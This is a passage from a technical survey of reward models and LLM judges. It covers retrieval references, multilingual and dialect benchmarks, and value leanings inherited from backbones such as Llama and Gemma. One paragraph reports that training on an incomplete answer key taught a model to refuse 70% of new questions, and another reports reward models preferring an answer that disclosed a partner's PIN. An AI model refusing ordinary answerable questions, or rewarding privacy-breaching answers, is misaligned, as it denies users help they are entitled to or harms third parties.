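Retrieval helps only if it finds the right text. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, a wrong reference lowered judges' agreement with experts from 0.46 (with no reference) to 0.21 on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Judges can also misread a relevant passage. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which judges checking citations accepted claims that the cited passage did not support.

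What the backbone learned can interfere with a model's use of evidence, even when that evidence is correct. When Lee and colleagues replaced the references in a set of science questions with random wrong ones, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Both models did well when the reference matched their own wrong answer, so they could follow the instructions. Asking GPT-4o to reason first made it worse at following the random references. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer models may largely avoid the problem.

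It makes sense for a judge to override a false reference when the aim is to find the truth, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges do so correctly. The same habit does harm when the reference is newer than the judge's training data. If a lake dried up after a reward model's training data ended, a retrieved news report would be right but would contradict what the backbone learned about the lake, so the model might wrongly override it.

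References can also be correct but incomplete. On NQ-open, a set of Google search questions, Yue and Vance's answer key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. Llama learned from this to refuse 70% of new questions, and scored slightly lower than before training. The problem is worse for tasks with many good answers. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct reference summary alongside a news article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article, apparently because it treated other valid summaries as mistakes.

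Reinforcement learning can also require a very large number of searches. One of Yue and Vance's runs calls a judge up to 30,720 times. With 20 claims per answer and one search per claim, that run could need more than 600,000 searches.

Finally, a well-informed reward cannot give the policy facts that it lacks. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes retrieving documents for each response and giving a reward of 1 if the response is consistent with them and 0 if it isn't. With the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the ideal policy's odds of writing a true answer instead of a false one are

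$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{true})}{\pi^{*}(\text{false})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{true})}{\pi_0(\text{false})}\, e^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting policy gives the right year for the village hall in one answer out of five. Training on that question would ideally raise the share to about 65%. If the starting policy never gives the right year, the share stays at zero, however good the documents are. The reward can still train the policy to answer "I don't know".

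## Judging languages other than English, dialects and cultures

Nearly all the tests described so far were in English, as is most preference data. To judge an answer in Swahili or Korean, a reward model has to read it, and its backbone learned nearly all its Swahili or Korean in pretraining. Nobody seems to have varied the mix of languages in a pretraining corpus and then trained reward models on the resulting backbones. The evidence comes from comparisons of existing backbones, with the usual confounds, and from experiments that change only the language of the preference data. Those experiments are causal, but they are evidence about pretraining only insofar as they rule out English preference data as the reason reward models do worse in other languages.

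### How a language reaches the score

A backbone learns a language from the text it sees in that language, and some corpora contain very little text that isn't English. The English-only filter on Olmo 3's web pages presumably let in other languages only through quotations, mixed-language pages and pages it misclassified. Meta and Alibaba haven't disclosed the mix of languages in the pretraining data for their multilingual backbones. Even a published percentage could mislead, because corpora differ in size. A language that made up 0.1% of Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens would have 18 billion tokens, while one that made up 0.5% of a 2-trillion-token corpus would have only 10 billion.

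The tokeniser also depends on a corpus, because it gives common strings their own tokens and splits rare ones. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gives the example that "building" may be a single token while "buildin'" may become three. The effect can be larger in other scripts. A Thai character takes three bytes in the usual encoding, and many tokenisers build tokens from bytes, so a tokeniser fitted to very little Thai may use up to three tokens per character. The backbone then has to assemble words from fragments before it can judge them.

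Elle tested how much this matters, but only for dialects of English. Text in African American English took 0.07 more tokens per word than the same content in standard American English, and chat models solved fewer reasoning problems written in it. Elle then split the problems into single characters for nine chat models. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, so how the tokeniser splits a prompt doesn't seem to cause the gap. But the models had been trained on the usual tokens, so the tokeniser may still have affected what they learned. The result is also weak evidence about Thai, since the two dialects share an alphabet.

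A reward model can also use what it learned in one language to judge another. Suppose it trains on an English pair and then has to rank a Korean pair. By the update rule that Razin and colleagues derived, which assumes that only the reward head changes, one training step widens the gap between the Korean answers' scores by

$$\Delta\,\text{gap}_{\text{ko}} = \eta\, g\,(h^{+}_{\text{ko}} - h^{-}_{\text{ko}})^{\top}(h^{+}_{\text{en}} - h^{-}_{\text{en}})$$

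If the backbone represents "this answer dodges the question" in much the same direction in English and Korean, the product is positive and the English label also improves the Korean ranking. If the backbone learned little Korean, the two Korean states may differ mainly in ways unrelated to quality, and the English label then has little effect on the Korean ranking.

A reward model can also shift the scores of all answers in one language by the same amount. The shift cancels when two answers in the same language are compared, so the model can rank answers well within each language and still give scores that developers can't compare across languages.

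### M-RewardBench

In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of how well reward models judge text in languages other than English. They translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and dropped prompts that contained several errors or ideas specific to English. This left 2,869 pairs in each language. They then tested about 25 models of three kinds: prompted chat models, standard reward models, and implicit reward models trained with DPO.

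The prompted models scored 3% lower on average in other languages than in English. Standard and implicit reward models both scored more than 8% lower, and the worst of them more than 13% lower. The table shows the change in points for the ten models with the highest multilingual scores.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven prompted chat models, average | −1.7 | −6.1 | −4.4 | −1.6 |
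| URM, built on Llama 3.1 8B | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM, built on Qwen2 7B | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B, trained with DPO | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

Several of the prompted models are much larger than the three trained on English preferences, but size can't fully explain the difference, because Gemma 2 9B, which was only prompted, lost just 0.6 points in chat. Training on English preferences may have taught the other three to rely on cues that translation weakens, such as the polish of a strong model's English.

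Averaged over all the models, scores were highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%), and tended to be higher in languages with more data available. This looks like an effect of pretraining, but machine translation is also worse in languages with less data. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, scores fell by 1 to 3 points. Translation errors could therefore explain much of the 3% that the prompted models lost.

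They can't explain which languages each model found hardest, because all the models judged the same translations:

| Model | German | Greek | Hebrew | Hindi | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 72.9 | 74.2 |
| BTRM, built on Qwen2 7B | 73.2 | 60.5 | 70.3 | 60.9 | 64.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B, trained with DPO | 73.6 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 57.5 |

The Llama-based model did far worse in Hebrew than in Greek, while the Qwen-based model showed the opposite pattern. A bad Hebrew translation is an unlikely cause, since it would have hurt both models. English-only preference data is also unlikely, since it should put Greek and Hebrew at a similar disadvantage. The difference more probably comes from the backbones' pretraining text, tokenisers or post-training.

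*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) used the same benchmark to test whether overall scores shift between languages, with four prompted judges and four reward models. It mainly found that evaluators tend to give higher scores in languages with fewer resources. A developer who kept only training examples above a fixed score would therefore keep too many in those languages. The benchmark's translations came from Google Translate, not from professional human translators as the paper states, so some of the shift may be a response to machine-translated text.

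### Training in one language and judging in another

If English-only preference data caused the gap, training on preferences in the test language should close it. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* by machine-translating 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, and tested each on RewardBench translated into the same languages.

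| Test language | Llama, translated pairs | Llama, English pairs | Qwen, translated pairs | Qwen, English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

The English pairs worked better in every case, but much of their lead in Korean and Chinese came from the reasoning category, where machine translation may have damaged the code and mathematics in the training pairs. Without that category, the lead in Korean falls from 4.3 points to 1.4 for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen. In Chinese, the models trained on Chinese pairs move ahead, by 2.8 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained Llama model scored 54.7, close to chance, while the Chinese-trained one scored 68.7. English preferences therefore transfer well in most categories,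 but the experiment didn't compare them with Korean or Chinese speakers' preferences about untranslated text.

Hong and colleagues think that English training works better because it disturbs the backbone less. They took the final hidden states for one passage in five languages, stacked them into a matrix and calculated

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_5}$$

where the σ's are the matrix's singular values, largest first. If all five states point in the same direction, *f* is 1, and if they are equally long and at right angles to one another, it is 0.2. English training left *f* closest to its original value, and Korean training moved it furthest towards 1. They see this as a harmful collapse, but that doesn't follow from *f* alone. If an answer had the same hidden state in every language, English labels would transfer perfectly, as long as good and bad answers stayed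 apart. The measure compares only translations of the same passage, so it can't show whether they did.

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained six reward models from mT5, Google's multilingual model. They used summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese that people had rated in each language, rather than translated preference data. They then used each reward model to improve summaries in all the other languages. In the best cases, people preferred the improved summaries to those from the original policy more than 70% of the time.

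A reward model trained in another language sometimes beat one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up accidental preferences for particular words, which a policy can exploit only if it writes in the same language. Their evidence is slight, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model judged text in its own language and 63% when it judged text in another.

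Transfer across languages also depends on the subject. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on English answers from Reddit and tested them on machine translations. Their accuracy was 9 to 17 points higher than an untrained model's on simple explanations in Korean, Thai and Chinese, but only 0 to 4 points higher on science questions. Results were not noticeably worse in Thai, which probably has the least text online of the three.

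Preferences can transfer into English as well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages other than English, 30% of them in Chinese, from people fluent in each language. The paper trained one reward model from Llama 3.3 70B on these comparisons and another on the dataset's roughly 32,000 English ones. On RM-Bench, an English test, the multilingual model scored 82.4 and the English-trained model 79.9. On JudgeBench, also in English, the multilingual model scored lower, at 69.4 against 73.7. The RM-Bench result probably has more to do with style than language. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, the English-trained model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

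For widely used languages, the language of the preference data seems to matter less than its quality and subject, so the gap that Gureja and colleagues measured probably comes more from the backbones. None of these experiments shows whether the same holds for a language such as Yoruba, which may make up very little of a backbone's pretraining data.

### Backbones with broad and narrow language coverage

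Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, came closest to testing the backbone's effect directly. They used the same English data to train generative judges from four instruction-tuned backbones. The judges learned to write feedback and then give a score or choose between two answers. Two of the backbones, EuroLLM and Aya Expanse, were pretrained on relatively more non-English text than the others.

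| Backbone | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70.8 | 64.5 | −6.3 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 75.2 | 72.5 | −2.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75.3 | 73.2 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7 | 78.2 | +0.4 |

The judge built on Mistral lost the most outside English, and those built on the two highly multilingual backbones lost much less. All four judges trained on the same English data, so the differences must come from the backbones. But the judge built on Qwen lost nothing and scored highest in other languages, although only a small share of Qwen's corpus is non-English. Pombal and colleagues conclude that a larger share of non-English text doesn't necessarily make a better judge. Qwen's corpus is so large that a small share may still be a lot of text, or Qwen may be better at judging in general and able to apply that skill in any language it reads well. The backbones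 also had different post-training, so the comparison can't separate these possibilities.

Hong and colleagues compared the lengths of token embeddings in Llama and Qwen with those in OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained mainly on English. A token's embedding is the vector that represents it when it enters the model, and uneven lengths can reflect an uneven corpus. In OLMo and SmolLM, the lengths for English tokens had a different distribution from those for other languages, especially Korean and Chinese. In Llama and Qwen, the distributions were similar. Hong and colleagues didn't train reward models from OLMo or SmolLM. Doing so on the same 86,000 English pairs and testing in Korean would show much more directly how far transfer depends on Korean pretraining.

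### Newer multilingual reward models

The gap between English and the larger languages has since become small. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, with reasoning written by GPT-OSS-120B. The table compares them with R3, an earlier series trained only on English, and with two 49-billion-parameter generative models from Nvidia, one trained on English preferences and one on multilingual preferences. The test MM-Eval, in the last column, covers up to 18 languages and consists mostly of text from native speakers.

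| Model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 88.8 | 86.6 | 82.0 |
| R3, from Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 85.9 | 80.0 |
| mR3, from Qwen3 8B | 90.5 | 88.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| R3, from Qwen3 14B | 91.0 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| mR3, from Qwen3 14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| mR3, from Qwen2.5 14B | 88.2 | 85.4 | 81.5 |
| Nvidia 49B, English preferences | 88.7 | 88.3 | 75.5 |
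| Nvidia 49B, multilingual preferences | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 |

No model in the table scores more than 3 points lower on M-RewardBench than in English. Qwen3's gap was that small even without training as a judge, so much of the improvement since 2024 comes from better backbones. Training on the same 100,000 examples also produced a score of 89.2 with Qwen3 14B but 85.4 with Qwen2.5 14B.

Multilingual training data added a little more. At 8 billion parameters, mR3 beat R3 by 2.6 points in other languages, but also by 1.7 in English, so most of the gain wasn't specific to those languages. mR3 also had far more training examples than R3. Nvidia's multilingual preference data improved its model by 0.9 points in English and 0.8 in other languages, which suggests the model got better at judging in general.

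Standard reward models seem to have improved too. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues' reward model built on Qwen3 8B does better on M-RewardBench than the models Gureja and colleagues tested in 2024.

Anugraha and colleagues had their models read instructions and write their reasoning either in English or in the language of the answer. Using English for both still worked best at every model size, even when the answer was in another language, presumably because the backbones had seen the most reasoning in English. Reasoning in the answer's own language improved most with training. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the factual accuracy of such reasoning at 2.78 out of 3 for mR3 14B, compared with 2.06 for Qwen3 14B without this training.

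Training a model to judge added little local knowledge. On INCLUDE, a set of questions about regional and cultural knowledge in 44 languages, mR3 training raised the three Qwen3 models' scores by only 0.9 to 1.5 points. But the same training raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a multilingual safety test from 78.4 to 90.0. Here too, training seems to teach rules more easily than facts. Qwen2.5 14B gained 5.8 points on INCLUDE, but this may be because it learned to reason before answering.

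These results also leave out most of the world's languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges of images and text, points out that none of M-RewardBench's 23 languages counts as low-resource, and adds Kazakh and Bengali for that reason. A small gap on M-RewardBench is therefore no evidence that a reward model can judge Kazakh text.

### What translated tests miss

A test translated from English measures whether a reward model still prefers the answers that an English-speaking labeller preferred. This is often the right thing to measure, since a wrong sum is still wrong in Polish. But the labels may no longer be right when the best answer depends on the country. If the preferred English answer tells someone with chest pain to call 911, its Polish translation is still labelled as the better answer, although the emergency number in Poland is 112.

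Translation can also hide errors of register. English has one word for "you", while German has the familiar "du" and the formal "Sie". If a translation program uses "du" in both answers to a bank customer, the pair can't test whether a reward model detects the wrong tone. Idioms cause a similar problem, because translating them literally may make both answers sound odd. Gureja and colleagues dropped prompts tied to English-speaking culture without adding any from elsewhere, which made their test more consistent across languages but less informative about culture. They say the benchmark doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences.

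Tests written in the language itself can rank models differently than translated tests do. In the table above, Nvidia's multilingual model and mR3 14B are almost level on M-RewardBench, but mR3 leads by about 10 points on MM-Eval. Unlike M-RewardBench, MM-Eval includes questions about language itself, such as finding words that sound alike, and answers that wrongly mix two languages. mR3's lead might therefore come from these tasks and not from judging natural writing better.

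Training data shows a similar split. Pombal and colleagues added examples in French, Portuguese and Chinese to their English data, either by translating English examples or by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new ones directly in each language. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on both versions:

| Added training data | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | Win rate of selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 64.6 | 61.4% |
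| Translated, three languages | 78.2 | 62.8 | 66.5% |
| Written directly, three languages | 76.9 | 64.8 | 68.7% |

The last column shows how often the best of 30 answers, as chosen by the judge, beat the original answer in French, Chinese and Hindi. The judge trained on translated data did better on the translated benchmark, M-RewardBench, but the judge trained on directly written data did better on MM-Eval and at choosing answers. A developer who used only M-RewardBench would have picked the judge that was worse at choosing answers. The differences are only a few points, and a language model wrote the "native" data, so that data may also contain English patterns.

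*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) trains a judge from Qwen3 8B to be less affected by translationese, the slightly unnatural wording typical of translations. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) describes another workaround, which is to translate every response into English and score the translation with an English reward model. The reward model then works in its strongest language, but the translation doesn't show whether a German response used the informal "du" or the formal "Sie".

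Tests of cultural awareness are newer still. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces what its researchers believe is the first such benchmark for reward models. They report that scores on it correlate strongly with how well language models trained with those reward models fit different cultures. The benchmark may measure both factual knowledge and judgments about manners, which have different origins. A backbone has to learn from its corpus which foods people serve at a Korean ancestral rite, while a reward model's judgment of how bluntly to refuse an invitation also depends on whose preferences the labels recorded.

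### Dialects of English

Researchers can rewrite a text in another dialect to change its form while keeping the language and, ideally, the meaning. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) removed the programming prompts from RewardBench and used a set of rules to convert the other 1,843 pairs into African American English. All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 4 points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model scored a refusal higher when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the answer that gave the number higher when the rules changed the question to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

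The reward models also scored the converted answers lower than the originals, even when the user's prompt was in African American English. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer such users in standard English. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what speakers of the dialect prefer. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect less favourably than one that used standard English.

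Results were much less clear for text written by people. Mire and colleagues took 2,365 texts in African American English, mostly tweets, and compared their scores with those of standard English versions also written by people. Six reward models preferred standard English, nine preferred African American English, and two had no clear preference. Part of the penalty on the converted text may therefore be due to awkward wording. In an earlier study, reviewers rated text converted by similar rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But tweets without a prompt are also unlike the text reward models normally score, so neither test is conclusive.

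Mire and colleagues suggest that a lack of African American English in preference data may partly explain the lower accuracy. Elle found signs of a problem that starts earlier, in pretraining. Nine pretrained models predicted the text of reasoning problems less well in African American English than in standard English. The average gap was 0.56 nats per token, so the probability they gave each correct token was lower by a factor of about 1.75 on average. One would expect such a gap if the corpora contained little of the dialect, but Elle trained no models and did not have figures for the dialect's share of any corpus.

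In one test, Elle also had ten reward models score single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens found only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The reward models therefore don't seem to penalise words just for being dialect. But "lil" and "Calculate" differ in much more than dialect, and neither is a sensible answer to the question.

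In another test, Elle changed only the dialect of a reasoning problem and kept the correct answer the same. On average, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and slightly higher for African American English on logic and planning problems, with no clear difference for mathematics. All the effects were small, and they may not change how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. The drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is better evidence of harm, because it means reward models chose the wrong answer more often.

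Elle compared two related reward models built on different versions of Llama 8B. The one built on the pretrained version scored answers 0.41 higher on average when the problem was in standard English than when it was in African American English. The one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured African American English by 0.19. Both versions came from the same pretraining, so pretraining alone did not determine which dialect the reward model favoured.

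## Values and tastes carried over from the backbone

A reward model often has to rank answers that are equally accurate. If a user asks whether to take a job abroad, one answer may stress independence and another the family left behind, and few labels in a general preference dataset will help decide between them. The backbone may then supply a leaning that no labeller expressed. Researchers have looked for such leanings in reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Some experiments keep the preference data and settings the same, so they show the effect of changing the backbone, but none of the experiments varies the pretraining corpus.

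### Scoring every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search. The researchers had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. Because the method scores every token, researchers don't have to guess in advance which answers a reward model might favour.

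One study examined ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models. One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data. Of these two, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

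Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. Christian and colleagues suspect these scores come from the preference data, where such words often appear in the rejected answer, rather than from pretraining.

A 2025 analysis measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens, then tested whether pairs with the same backbone family were more alike. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that the backbone explained 27% of the variance in similarity. That figure apparently comes from a regression on the backbone alone. When the 2025 analysis also included each model's developer, size and leaderboard position, leaderboard position explained most of the similarity and the backbone added little (p < 0.10).

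Leaderboard position is hard to separate from the backbone in this sample, though. Three of the Gemma-based models ranked second, third and fifth, and all six Llama-based ones ranked between tenth and twentieth. Models with neighbouring positions therefore usually shared a backbone, so some of the effect attributed to position may be due to the backbone. Equally, the 27% may include effects of size or preference data. Ten models give only 45 pairs, too few to separate these effects.

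### A liking for common words

Christian and colleagues also found that words that occur more often in English tended to score higher. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten reward models when the question asked for the "best" thing ever, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst".

After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the relationship between a word's frequency and its score remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, so a preference for positive words might explain the result for "best", but it can't explain why common words also score highly as the worst thing ever.

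The researchers compare this preference for common words to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things they encounter often. They suggest that the preference comes from the backbone, which learned in pretraining to give common words a high probability. It might also help explain why chatbots' answers are often generic. But the word frequencies came from a collection of British English, not from any backbone's corpus. Common words also appear often in preference data, so the effect may not come only from pretraining.

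### Agency and communion

"Love" and "freedom" are only two words, and it is easy to read a pattern into a list of favourites. The 2026 follow-up therefore used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability". Another covers communion, forming and keeping relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends".

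The researchers tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts. Half asked for the best or greatest thing in various wordings, and half for the worst. For each prompt, they took each model's median rank for the words on each list. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower.

The difference had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ranks are normally distributed, a d of 0.4 means that a random result from the group with the higher average exceeds a random one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

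The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. Llama-based models ranked communion words higher as answers for the worst thing ever than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. The reversal matters because a reward model that gave certain words high scores whatever the question would rank them highly on both positive and negative prompts.

A second set of word lists, on five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt, so those differences may have more to do with the words themselves than with any value they express.

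Llama-based models also lean toward agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models. On average, both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens: five and none for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 and 2.33 for a Llama-based model.

These ten models differ in preference data and size as well as backbone. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 to 8 billion. To find out whether the backbones were responsible, the researchers examined them directly.

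### The same leaning before preference training

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. In the instruction-tuned versions, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and this reversed on negative prompts. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so it was present before instruction tuning and reward model training. This is the best evidence that the pattern comes from pretraining.

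Other tastes are lost in later training. In the 2025 study, "God", "pizza" and "chocolate" were among the most likely answers from some pretrained Gemma models, but not among the top answers from either the instruction-tuned Gemma models or the reward models.

The follow-up also describes the difference between Gemma and Llama as if it were itself a reward model. The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the ideal policy in reinforcement learning, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. As before, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If π₁ is the starting policy and π₂ the finished one, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

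$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

where c(x) comes from the rescaling. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, *r* is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, although nobody trained one from the other. Researchers call it an implicit reward.

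In practice, the raw ratio gives too much weight to answers that neither model would write. A stray piece of code might be ten thousand times as likely under Llama as under Gemma and still have almost no chance of appearing. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If *p* is Gemma's probability for an answer and *q* is Llama's, the mixture-weighted score is

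$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here is how it works with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Gemma (*p*) | Llama (*q*) | log *q* − log *p* | Mixture-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0.31 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The raw log-ratio ranks the code first. The weighted score ranks "Freedom" first and leaves the code close to zero.

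To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original using the fine-tuning prompt format, all ten words ranked in the top ten.

They next compared the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" question. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a pair of asterisks used for bold type. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion).

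The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. The researchers interpret this as a leaning that gets stronger in larger models, but the weighted score also grows when a model puts more of its probability on its top answer. The gap may have grown simply because larger models concentrate more probability on one answer to a one-word question.

If a policy and a reward model share a backbone, the preferences they inherit from it could compound. The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy close to its original preferences, while the reward model pushes it further in the same direction. Even a small difference in score can have a large effect. The Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first gave it 3.36 and gave its best-scoring variant of "love" 3.25. With a β of 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the optimal policy's odds of answering "freedom" over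 that variant would rise by a factor of about nine. This assumes the training code doesn't rescale the scores. The follow-up did not train any policies to test the effect.

### How much preference training removes

To isolate the effect of the backbone, the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models, with one model in each pair built from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and the other from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Both models in a pair had the same preference data, Bradley–Terry loss and settings. The researchers trained one pair on about 77,000 Skywork preferences and the others on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from Unified Feedback, a separate collection. Every run made two passes through its data.

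The researchers saved the Skywork models every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each saved copy. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. At 16 pairs per step, training had used about 64,000 pairs by step 4,000, so the gap stopped narrowing before the first pass through the data ended.

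The two models' scores moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data evidently contained some information about these words, and it moved both models towards a middle position that neither reached.

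Across the finished models, the amount of preference data mattered, but its source made little difference. Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 preference pairs or more. This threshold is rough because the paper compares only a few amounts of data. The plateau in the Skywork run also makes it unclear why more pairs would have helped.

The threshold did not hold for a third backbone. In an exploratory test, reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma. The gap between Qwen and the others did not narrow with the Skywork data and may have widened. The gap remained after training on 106,000 Unified Feedback pairs.

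This experiment is causal evidence that the choice of backbone affects which values a reward model favours. It doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning, because all three backbones had been through both. For Llama and Gemma, the log-probabilities of the pretrained models provide some of the missing evidence.

### Reward models that keep their ability to write

The follow-up includes one result from much larger preference sets, on the Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs) that Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Earlier theoretical work had shown that training through a new reward head, which starts with random weights, can distort what the backbone learned in pretraining. The reward model may then do worse on unfamiliar prompts.

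A GRM keeps the backbone's original output layer, the one that predicts the next token, next to the new reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimises a mixture of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The model is trained on two losses, and α sets the balance between them. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second trains the model to keep its ability to generate text, and its simplest version raises the probability of the preferred responses. This second loss penalizes changes to the hidden states that help the reward head but make the model worse at predicting text.

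Yang and colleagues trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in three ways, using 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset and on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with different prompts.

| Method | Held-out pairs, 40,000 | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 | Held-out pairs, 400,000 | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 |
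|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, only the head trained | 63.9 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.2 | 79.8 |

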